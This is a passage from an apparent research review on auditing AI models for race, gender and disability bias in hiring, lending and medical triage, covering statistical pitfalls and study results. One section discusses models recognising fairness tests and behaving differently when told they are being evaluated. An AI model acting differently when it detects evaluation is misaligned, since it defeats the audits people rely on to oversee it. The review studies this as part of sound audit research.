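Vohra and Ravikiran show how a test can mislead when names are not properly crossed with applications. They reworded the prompt for a subset of their applications, and Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the subset had, by chance, paired Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. When they compared scores on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

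Finally, testers should send some requests to the model more than once, because its answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Repeated runs show how much the answers differ when nothing relevant has changed. The statistical analysis depends on this noise floor.

### One résumé in twelve versions

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) combined most of these steps in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection covering 24 occupational categories and turned each into twelve versions, one male and one female for each of six groups (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, a man might be described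 as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic".

Five models read each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. They estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. When told to consider the entire profile, every model in both roles gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The male versions also got higher average salaries within each of the six groups. Differences between the groups were less consistent. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons and Llama in none.

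The salary gap could come from the name line (name, title and pronouns) or from the descriptive wording. To separate the two, the researchers took the white and Black versions of 300 résumés and added versions that paired each man's name line with the woman's wording and each woman's name line with the man's wording. The table gives the rise in estimated salary from changing one part to the male version while holding the other fixed.

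| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45% (not significant) | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47% (not significant) | 2.85% |

The wording raised the salary in all eight cases, and the name line did so in four. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. The name line's effect is better evidence of different treatment by gender, because the wording included phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, and an employer might reasonably pay those jobs differently. Paying differently based on the wording would still disadvantage women if they describe themselves that way more often,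 but the researchers took the phrases from lists written by a language model and did not test them on people.

All five models come from generations released in 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. GPT-3.5 is missing from the table because OpenAI has retired it.

### Why outputs disagree about the same candidate

The salaries in Keita and colleagues' study favoured men, but the job lists showed little effect of gender. The first job on the list was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. Men's and women's lists shared few titles, but this is not in itself evidence of bias, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped as much as two lists from the same prompt. The written recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, largely because the models repeated words from the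 résumés.

Scores and callbacks can show different gaps simply because callbacks depend on a cutoff. Suppose a name lowers an applicant's score by two points out of 100, and the employer calls everyone who scores at least 70. Only applicants who would otherwise have scored 70 or 71 lose their calls. The callback rate may therefore barely change, even though every applicant with that name scores lower.

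The studies also measured different judgements. GPT-3.5 gave women higher hiring scores in Gaebler and colleagues' study and lower salaries in Keita's. The wording of the résumés may explain part of this, but a model could also recommend a woman for a job and still predict lower pay for her because it learned from its training text that women tend to earn less. Similarly, all nineteen of Törnberg's models rated people with Black names as more hireable, but eighteen rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected only the judgement that auditors check most often, though the study did not test this.

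An auditor should measure whatever the employer will act on, using the employer's own cut-off. If a recruiter sees both a score and a written summary, the auditor should test both, because a lukewarm summary can keep an applicant from getting an interview even when the score is fair and high enough.

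## Separating a real disparity from noise and test effects

The decisions in an audit usually differ somewhat between groups. The names may have caused the gap, but it could also come from chance, the formula the auditor used, or the wording of the prompt.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applications got different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. The model accepted only the white name in 953 of these and only the Black name in 443, which gave the gap of 2.12 percentage points. Swapping the name changed nothing in the other pairs, so they affect the size of the gap but not which name it favours.

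McNemar's test shows whether a split of 953 to 443 is further from even than chance would explain. If the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss, and each side would get about 698. Write b and c for the two counts. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for the counts being whole numbers. With no real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would essentially never reach 186. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in twice as many pairs, but these split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so the statistic is only 0.5.

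The coin-toss argument assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and a posting that makes one pair a close call probably does the same to the other three. In the worst case, the four pairs would always agree and count as one observation, and the statistic would fall to about a quarter of its value. After that drop, a statistic of 186 would still be significant, but one of 8 would not. To allow for this, they drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, with repeats allowed, kept all four pairs from each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

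With too few independent cases, an audit cannot produce a statistically significant result, however many requests the auditor sends. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared seven kinds of patient with a white man, partly on six invented cases. Six differences can point up or down in only 2⁶ = 64 ways, so even if all six point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons, so the study relied mainly on another 50 cases.

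An auditor who makes many comparisons is likely to find some "significant" gaps by luck. With 36 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 84%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, so their threshold fell to 0.0036, and two of their racial gaps were no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports.

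### How often an agent disagrees with itself

Two answers can also differ because the agent can answer the same application differently each time. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran a clinical agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times on each of sixteen invented patients, using identical wording each time. The agent worked through several steps, from triage to prescribing, and the researchers compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

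Two runs of the same prompt gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. This rate, the noise floor, was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor maker explained the differences. Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but not in one run on a company's servers. An auditor who finds that changing a patient's race changes 9% of decisions may have measured only noise.

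It doesn't follow that a rate near the floor shows fairness. Suppose an agent accepts an application with probability p under one name and q under another. Two runs, one with each name, disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average noise floor for the two names, and the second is the square of the real effect. If the agent accepts one name 50% of the time and the other 60%, the average floor is 49% and the rate of disagreement is 50%. A bias that denies interviews to ten more applicants in every hundred therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one percentage point. McNemar's test is much better at detecting this bias because it uses the direction of each disagreement. It can still miss biases that cancel out, as when a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs.

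### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

Audits that compare several groups often report the spread, which is the highest group's score minus the lowest. In an early draft of AgentFairBench, a test of hiring, lending and triage decisions, Morla and colleagues scored each profile under six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. The spread was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, which they misread as a substantial disparity. Nearly all of the excess arose because the highest and lowest of six noisy scores tend to be further apart than two noisy scores, even when there is no disparity between groups.

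The more scores one draws, the further apart the highest and lowest tend to be, even when nothing distinguishes them. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x, and draw k scores. The point x lies between the lowest and the highest unless all k scores are at or below it, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up over all points gives the expected range:

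E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, which is about 2.25 times as large. This factor depends somewhat on the shape of the distribution. If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected ranges are 1/3 and 5/7, and the factor is 2.14.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent accepts each application with probability 0.1, two runs differ 18% of the time, but six runs include both a yes and a no 47% of the time. The table shows, for an agent with no bias, how many times larger the spread across groups will be than the difference between two runs.

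| Groups compared | Scores on a bell curve | Yes or no, 50% accepted | Yes or no, 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

Morla and colleagues corrected the comparison by using the variation between repeated runs to simulate how far six scores would spread without bias, then comparing the real spread with that. Under the faulty comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt had spreads above the noise floor. Under the corrected one, only 10 did, mostly with a model whose repeated runs varied so little that its noise floor was close to zero.

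### What AgentFairBench found

The public part of AgentFairBench has 48 invented profiles in which only the name signals identity: 24 for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for triage. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using up to five prompts for each model. The simplest prompt asked for a decision directly. Three others told the model to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information. The fifth was a control that added words without asking for reasoning.

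For each of the 34 combinations, the researchers compared the spread with the corrected noise floor. They also shuffled the group labels among the six scores for each profile 10,000 times. If the real group averages differ more than the shuffled ones, the model consistently favours some groups, even if only slightly.

Only two combinations, both with Llama, had spreads clearly above the noise floor, and neither showed a consistent order among the groups in the shuffling test. Four others, all in hiring, had a consistent order but a spread no wider than noise. In all four, white men's names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of them, Sonnet accepted 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an adverse impact ratio of 0.77.

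The evidence for a tilt against white men is suggestive. Morla and colleagues picked out the lowest of six groups after seeing the results, and each group had only five names. However, white men's names ranked last or second to last for every model, both on the original hiring profiles and on twelve the researchers added later. The benchmark could easily miss an effect of moderate size. The researchers checked their software by planting a 25-point penalty in a simulated model, but that was far larger than any disparity they found in a real model.

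The conditions are also less like agents than the benchmark's name suggests, as Morla and colleagues acknowledge. Each is a single model call, so the debate takes place within one answer, and a request for more information gets no reply. Disparities did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate, but this is little evidence about an agent that searches, reads the results and acts on them. In such an agent, a small early difference, such as which medical test it orders, changes the information it has later.

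### When the format changes the answer

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that audits disagree partly because they ask the question in different ways. The study gave fourteen models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to suggest race and gender. Each model rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

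When the models rated appeals one at a time, they gave people with Black names 0.09 points more than people with white names, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian names. When they ranked appeals, people with Asian names came 0.067 positions behind people with white names, and there was no clear effect for Black names. The same models appear to favour or penalise Asian applicants depending on the format. Rozado describes a similar pattern in hiring. Models scored men and women about equally when they saw one résumé at a time, but more often picked the woman when choosing between two equally qualified candidates.

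Lukk also compared transparent sets, in which only the names differed, with disguised sets, in which each person also had a different story. In transparent sets that varied race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised sets it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The reason for a person's need mattered far more than race, as people whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves.

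Some of the $121 may be noise. Lukk took the absolute value of each model's gap, so random differences add up instead of cancelling. Different stories leave more room for such differences than identical ones. Lukk's design did not include a placebo test, using disguised sets in which all the names come from one group, which would have helped measure this noise.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

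Vohra and Ravikiran added that placebo when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated single applications built from AgentFairBench profiles, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked sets of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Their 36 planned comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men, for each task in each format. None was significant after correction.

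The one main test chosen before data collection was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring reverses between rating and ranking. The estimated difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone provides little evidence about whether the gap reverses.

The researchers therefore tested their method by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and trying to recover them. A planted disparity of 0.50 came out as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence intervals included zero, so the method could not reliably detect effects as small as those in dispute. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) used a weaker control, checking only that three models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. That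 shows the models used the résumés, but not that the audit would detect a slight bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran's best evidence comes from equivalence tests, in which the auditor chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any larger gap. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside the margin. They used Lukk's published effects as margins. In hiring, any difference in ratings between Black and white names was at most 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. After they added 600 more ranking sets, any difference in rank was at most 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra sets after seeing the first result.

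These bounds leave several possibilities open. Lukk's ranking penalty fell on Asian names, but the equivalence test in hiring compared Black names with white ones, so a penalty for Asian applicants could still exist. The smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, two to three times the published effect. A slight preference for Black names in ratings is also quite plausible, since they scored 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and both ordinary confidence intervals exclude zero. The researchers did not check whether each model had inferred race from the names, and their results might not hold when an employer's software forces a strict order.

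They also ran Lukk's original appeals through the same five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but both confidence intervals included zero. Lukk's reversal may therefore be real but specific to charitable appeals, or it may be too small to matter much anywhere.

### The advantage of being listed first

A position effect is a change in a decision caused only by where an option appears in a list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, the applicant listed first of four gained 0.11 positions on average (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between groups, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

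Rotating the order of the names cancels the position effect in a test, but a real product has to list someone first. If it sorts applicants by surname or application date, and one group tends to come earlier, the position effect becomes a disparity between groups.

The labels on the applications can also affect a model's choices. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested lists of fifteen résumés, one of which matched the job. A small model trained on such lists did well when the match came first, largely because it favoured the label "A", which the first résumé always had. Auditors should therefore rotate labels and positions separately.

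### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. To see how often models recognise one, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new conversation and asked what the request was for. When given a list of possible purposes, models chose "fairness test" for all the transparent sets and 70% of the disguised ones. But they also chose it for 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself probably prompted the answer. When models answered in their own words, they described 89% of transparent sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of disguised ones.

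The wording of such questions matters in other settings too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

It is harder to show that recognition changes decisions. Lukk suggests that recognition may explain why the models divided money equally, since they rarely did so when the appeals differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is a reason to treat people differently. Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared ties even when applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which suggests the simpler explanation that models correctly treat identical applications identically.

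*Value Leakage* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though about a different bias, in which a model's own values affect its answers. Telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all of them. Most had shown little sign of suspecting a test beforehand. Disguised sets are therefore a sensible precaution, and they also avoid the uninformative ties.

### Before writing "biased" or "no bias found"

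An auditor should write "biased" only if all of these hold:

1. The gap has a clear direction, and it is larger than chance would explain when the analysis treats each profile or job posting as one case.
2. It remains significant after correction for every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the report.
3. Any noise floor comes from repeated runs under the product's own settings, and covers as many groups as the spread it is compared with.
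4. Every group had the same applications, and names rotated through all positions and labels. In *Minimal But Conditional*, an apparent preference for experienced candidates came mostly from how the résumés were built.
5. The gap appears with several names per group and in the format the product uses.

"No bias found" needs different evidence:

1. The model noticed the identity cue, and its decisions had room to differ, unlike those of an agent that accepts everyone.
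2. The method recovered a planted disparity as small as the smallest gap that would matter.
3. The auditor chose that smallest gap in advance, and the confidence interval rules out anything larger. Young and Matthews could say this of pain ratings, where every difference was within one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, their first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points, so they reported "no detected difference, not proof of none".
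4. The statement names the model and its settings, the groups, the cues and the decision tested. In Young and Matthews' study, the share of answers giving the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, so a result for one configuration may not hold for another.

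## Results in hiring, credit and medical decisions

In most hiring audits of recent language models, women and Black applicants do slightly better than men and white applicants with the same record, while disabled applicants do slightly worse. The gaps are usually a few percentage points and vary with the model, the identity cue and the question. Evidence on credit and medicine is more limited. In the largest recent audit of pain treatment, changing the model or its settings altered decisions far more than changing the patient's race or sex.

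### Fourteen models and one set of applications

Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs at large US employers. To study gender, they made four versions of each candidate (a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman) and compared men with women of the same race. This gave 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured white or male candidates, and "n.s." marks a gap that is not significant after correcting for the number of models.

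| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
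| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 (n.s.) | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, rejecting about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with white names. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of candidates, including about 22% of men and 28% of women. The adverse impact ratio for men was therefore about 0.79, the only result in the study that fails the four-fifths rule.

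Gao and colleagues attribute the shift since 2023 to post-training. They suggest that it first pushed models past equality, then brought them closer to it as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps that went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but other companies' models do not. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

The researchers also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and they take this as a sign of a common cause. But the pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps is 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without that model. The figures for GPT-oss-120b also need checking, because it accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though the applications were built in the same way.

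### Race, gender and disability in 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they used public labour data to generate 100 candidates with known education, experience, grades and skills. They made eight versions of each candidate, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A name can suggest race or gender but not disability, so each résumé stated all three outright in a block of personal details. Each model made 70,800 choices, and for each one it had to pick between résumés from two different candidates.

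Because the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as identity, the researchers needed a regression to separate the effects. For candidates i and j, they estimated

log[P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁·ΔFemale + β₂·ΔBlack + β₃·ΔDisabled + (weights × differences in qualifications) + (effect of order)

Here Δ is the difference between the two candidates, so ΔFemale is 1 when i is a woman and j is a man. For the twenty post-trained models, β₁ was 0.119, β₂ was 0.079 and β₃ was −0.066. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

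These percentages can make the effects seem larger than they are. When a man and a woman have equal records, a ratio of 1.13 means that the woman wins 53 times in 100. Being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education, but it helped less than three extra months of work experience did.

All twenty models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability was positive in some models and negative in others, and only the average was clearly negative. The advantage for women was larger in higher-paid occupations, and the penalty for disability was larger in occupations where more disabled people work.

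The models also valued the same skills differently depending on who had them. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log odds by 0.19 for a non-disabled white man, but by 0.31 to 0.33 for someone who differed from him in gender, race or disability. Wang and colleagues compare the models to human evaluators who assume that a disadvantaged applicant had to be more able to earn the same credentials. But among the human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better credentials helped applicants with white names more.

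The researchers took their human baseline from a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 169 correspondence experiments from several countries between 2005 and 2020. In those experiments, employers gave women 4% more positive responses than men, Black applicants 32% fewer than white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants. On average, the post-trained models gave women 13% more positive responses than men, Black applicants 9% more than white applicants, and disabled applicants 6% fewer than non-disabled applicants.

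This comparison is only rough. The employers decided whether to contact one applicant, usually with only a name to suggest race, whereas the models had to choose between two résumés with explicit labels. The size of the employers' bias also varies between experiments. In Kline and colleagues' study of large US employers, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer contacts than white applicants, so the models favoured Black candidates about as much as those employers disfavoured them.

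### Before and after post-training

Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after post-training, which let Wang and colleagues compare ten such pairs with the same architecture. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

The weights on qualifications rose too, by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and barely responded to education or experience, let alone identity. Some of the growth in the identity effects therefore comes from the models becoming more responsive to résumés in general. Dividing each identity effect by the effect of a year's work experience adjusts for this.

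| Candidate | Chance against an equal rival, before | After | Worth in months of experience, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (against a man) | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black (against white) | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled (against non-disabled) | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Post-training widened all three gaps on the first measure, but on the second it slightly raised the advantages for women and Black candidates and cut the penalty for disability by about 40%. Both results are correct. The first measure is more relevant to an employer choosing between two equal applicants, because it gives an applicant's actual chance of losing. The second is more useful for judging whether post-training made models give more weight to disability, and it suggests that post-training did not.

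The experiment is still much better evidence about post-training than a comparison of old and new models, which differ in many other ways. But it does not show whether post-training created the preferences or taught the model to answer the question and so revealed associations it had already learned.

### Training data and internal signals

To find out why disabled candidates fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. Its post-training data include 110,295 safety examples, which the researchers sorted with a language model and spot-checked by hand. About 4.6% of these mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

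The researchers also examined the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new set of numbers. They started with résumés for two white, non-disabled men and changed one label on the first, for example to "disabled". At each layer, they measured how far this change moved the numbers towards choosing the first candidate. They did this for the model before and after post-training, then subtracted the earlier result from the later one. At the final layer, post-training had shifted the label's effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. In two other pairs of models, disability again had the least favourable shift on average.

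Neither finding establishes a cause. The safety examples make up only 5% of Olmo-3's post-training data, and the link between fewer mentions and worse treatment is based on three groups in one model family. The numbers at the final layer almost directly determine the answer, so the internal measurement largely restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A proper test would add examples about disability, repeat the post-training and check whether the penalty shrinks.

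### Why hiring studies disagree

There is only weak evidence for the most popular explanation, the age of the model. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it gave higher scores to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The two studies found biases in opposite directions in the same model, or in versions sold under the same name, so age cannot be the whole explanation. The matched pairs test the effect of post-training, not age.

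Models decide differently when an application states the applicant's identity than when it only implies it. Rozado had twenty models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions. When the gender field was removed and only the names indicated gender, the share fell to 54.1%, so the field accounted for about a third of the tilt toward women. In a similar test of ethnicity, a very small disadvantage for white candidates disappeared when the label was removed. This may help explain why explicit labels produced more consistent tilts in Wang's study than names did in Gao's.

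Results also depend on what the model is asked to decide. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men, although most hiring audits of recent models find that they favour women. Rozado also asked the models to choose people for bad outcomes, such as a layoff, an eviction or the blame for a failed project. If the models simply preferred women, they should have picked men for these about as often as they picked women for promotions, but they picked men only 51.3% of the time. This is good evidence that a preference found in one kind of decision may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show why, because the good and bad scenarios also involved different documents.

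Researchers have also tested whether the format of the question matters, with mixed results. When a model must choose between two people, a tiny preference can decide the outcome, while a score or a yes-or-no decision may hide it. Lukk and Rozado both report preferences that depend on the format, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear effect of format in hiring. The order of the candidates can matter more than their gender. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of order on average, so the effect also depends on the models or the prompt.

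None of these studies varied all four factors at once with the same models, so we can't yet say how much of the disagreement each factor explains.

### Applications written by machines

An agent may also favour some applicants because of the software that wrote their application. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. A model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, one of them its own, and chose the one it judged stronger.

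Most models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models after controlling for quality, which they estimated from features of the text. They define this bias as the model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the human one, so 82% means that it chose its own 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The results were less consistent when the rival summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own writing, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not.

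In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting. These figures probably overstate the effect in practice, because the models were given only the résumé summaries. A real screening agent also reads the work history, which is identical in both versions.

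In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) found that this favoritism shrank when the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points.

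Even a small advantage can change who gets an interview. For each job, Pagan and colleagues ranked fifty candidates by their CVs alone and split them into a stronger and a weaker half. They then gave each half letters written by a different model. Noise in the scores cost about 8% of the stronger half their places even when everyone used the same model. In the worst case, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stronger half's letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker half's, another 7.3% of the stronger half (1.8 of the 25 candidates) lost their places compared with a test in which everyone used Llama.

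Most of the preference seems to come from style rather than from hidden signs of which model wrote the letter. Evaluators gave higher scores to letters that were easy to read and closely followed the wording of the job advertisement. Measurable features like these explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model wrote the letter.

Pagan and colleagues worry that the bias will hurt poorer applicants, who may have to run a small free model on their own computer. The two local models in the study did receive the lowest scores. But many poorer applicants can use a free online chatbot instead, and the study did not measure which tools different groups use. If groups do use different tools, a preference for one model's style would create a disparity between groups that swapping applicants' names could not reveal.

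### One model used by many employers

Kline and colleagues found that human discrimination varies widely between employers, so an applicant rejected by one company could still do well at another. Wang and colleagues warn that language models could remove this possibility, because models from every developer they tested showed similar biases. This is a conjecture, as they did not follow applicants across employers.

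Suppose someone applies for ten similar jobs and each employer accepts 20% of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 80%. The average acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would show nothing unusual.

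Using different models may not help much. Pagan and colleagues found that their nine evaluators ranked candidates in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately mixed strong and weaker candidates, which makes agreement easier. Agreement is desirable when the models are right, but they may also share mistakes about the same person. Measuring that would require sending one person's application to many employers' systems and comparing the errors.

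### Groups of agents judging credit and income

Some companies have several agents discuss a case before deciding, hoping they will correct one another. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes financial decisions fairer to men and women. The agents used 763 records from a German bank to identify customers with a high credit risk, and 488 US records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

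The researchers tested eight groups of three different models on the credit data and twelve such groups on the income data. In one format, the agents saw one another's answers from the start and refined them. In the other, each agent wrote a draft alone before seeing the others' drafts. The agents discussed each case until all three agreed or five rounds had passed. The table shows the gap in income-prediction accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the groups.

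| Models in the group | Each model alone | Shared answers from the start | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first group had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. On the credit data, a group's accuracy gap was typically 8% smaller than that of one of its members working alone, but in the worst 5% of comparisons it was at least 45% larger. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a company cannot predict how biased a group will be by testing its members separately.

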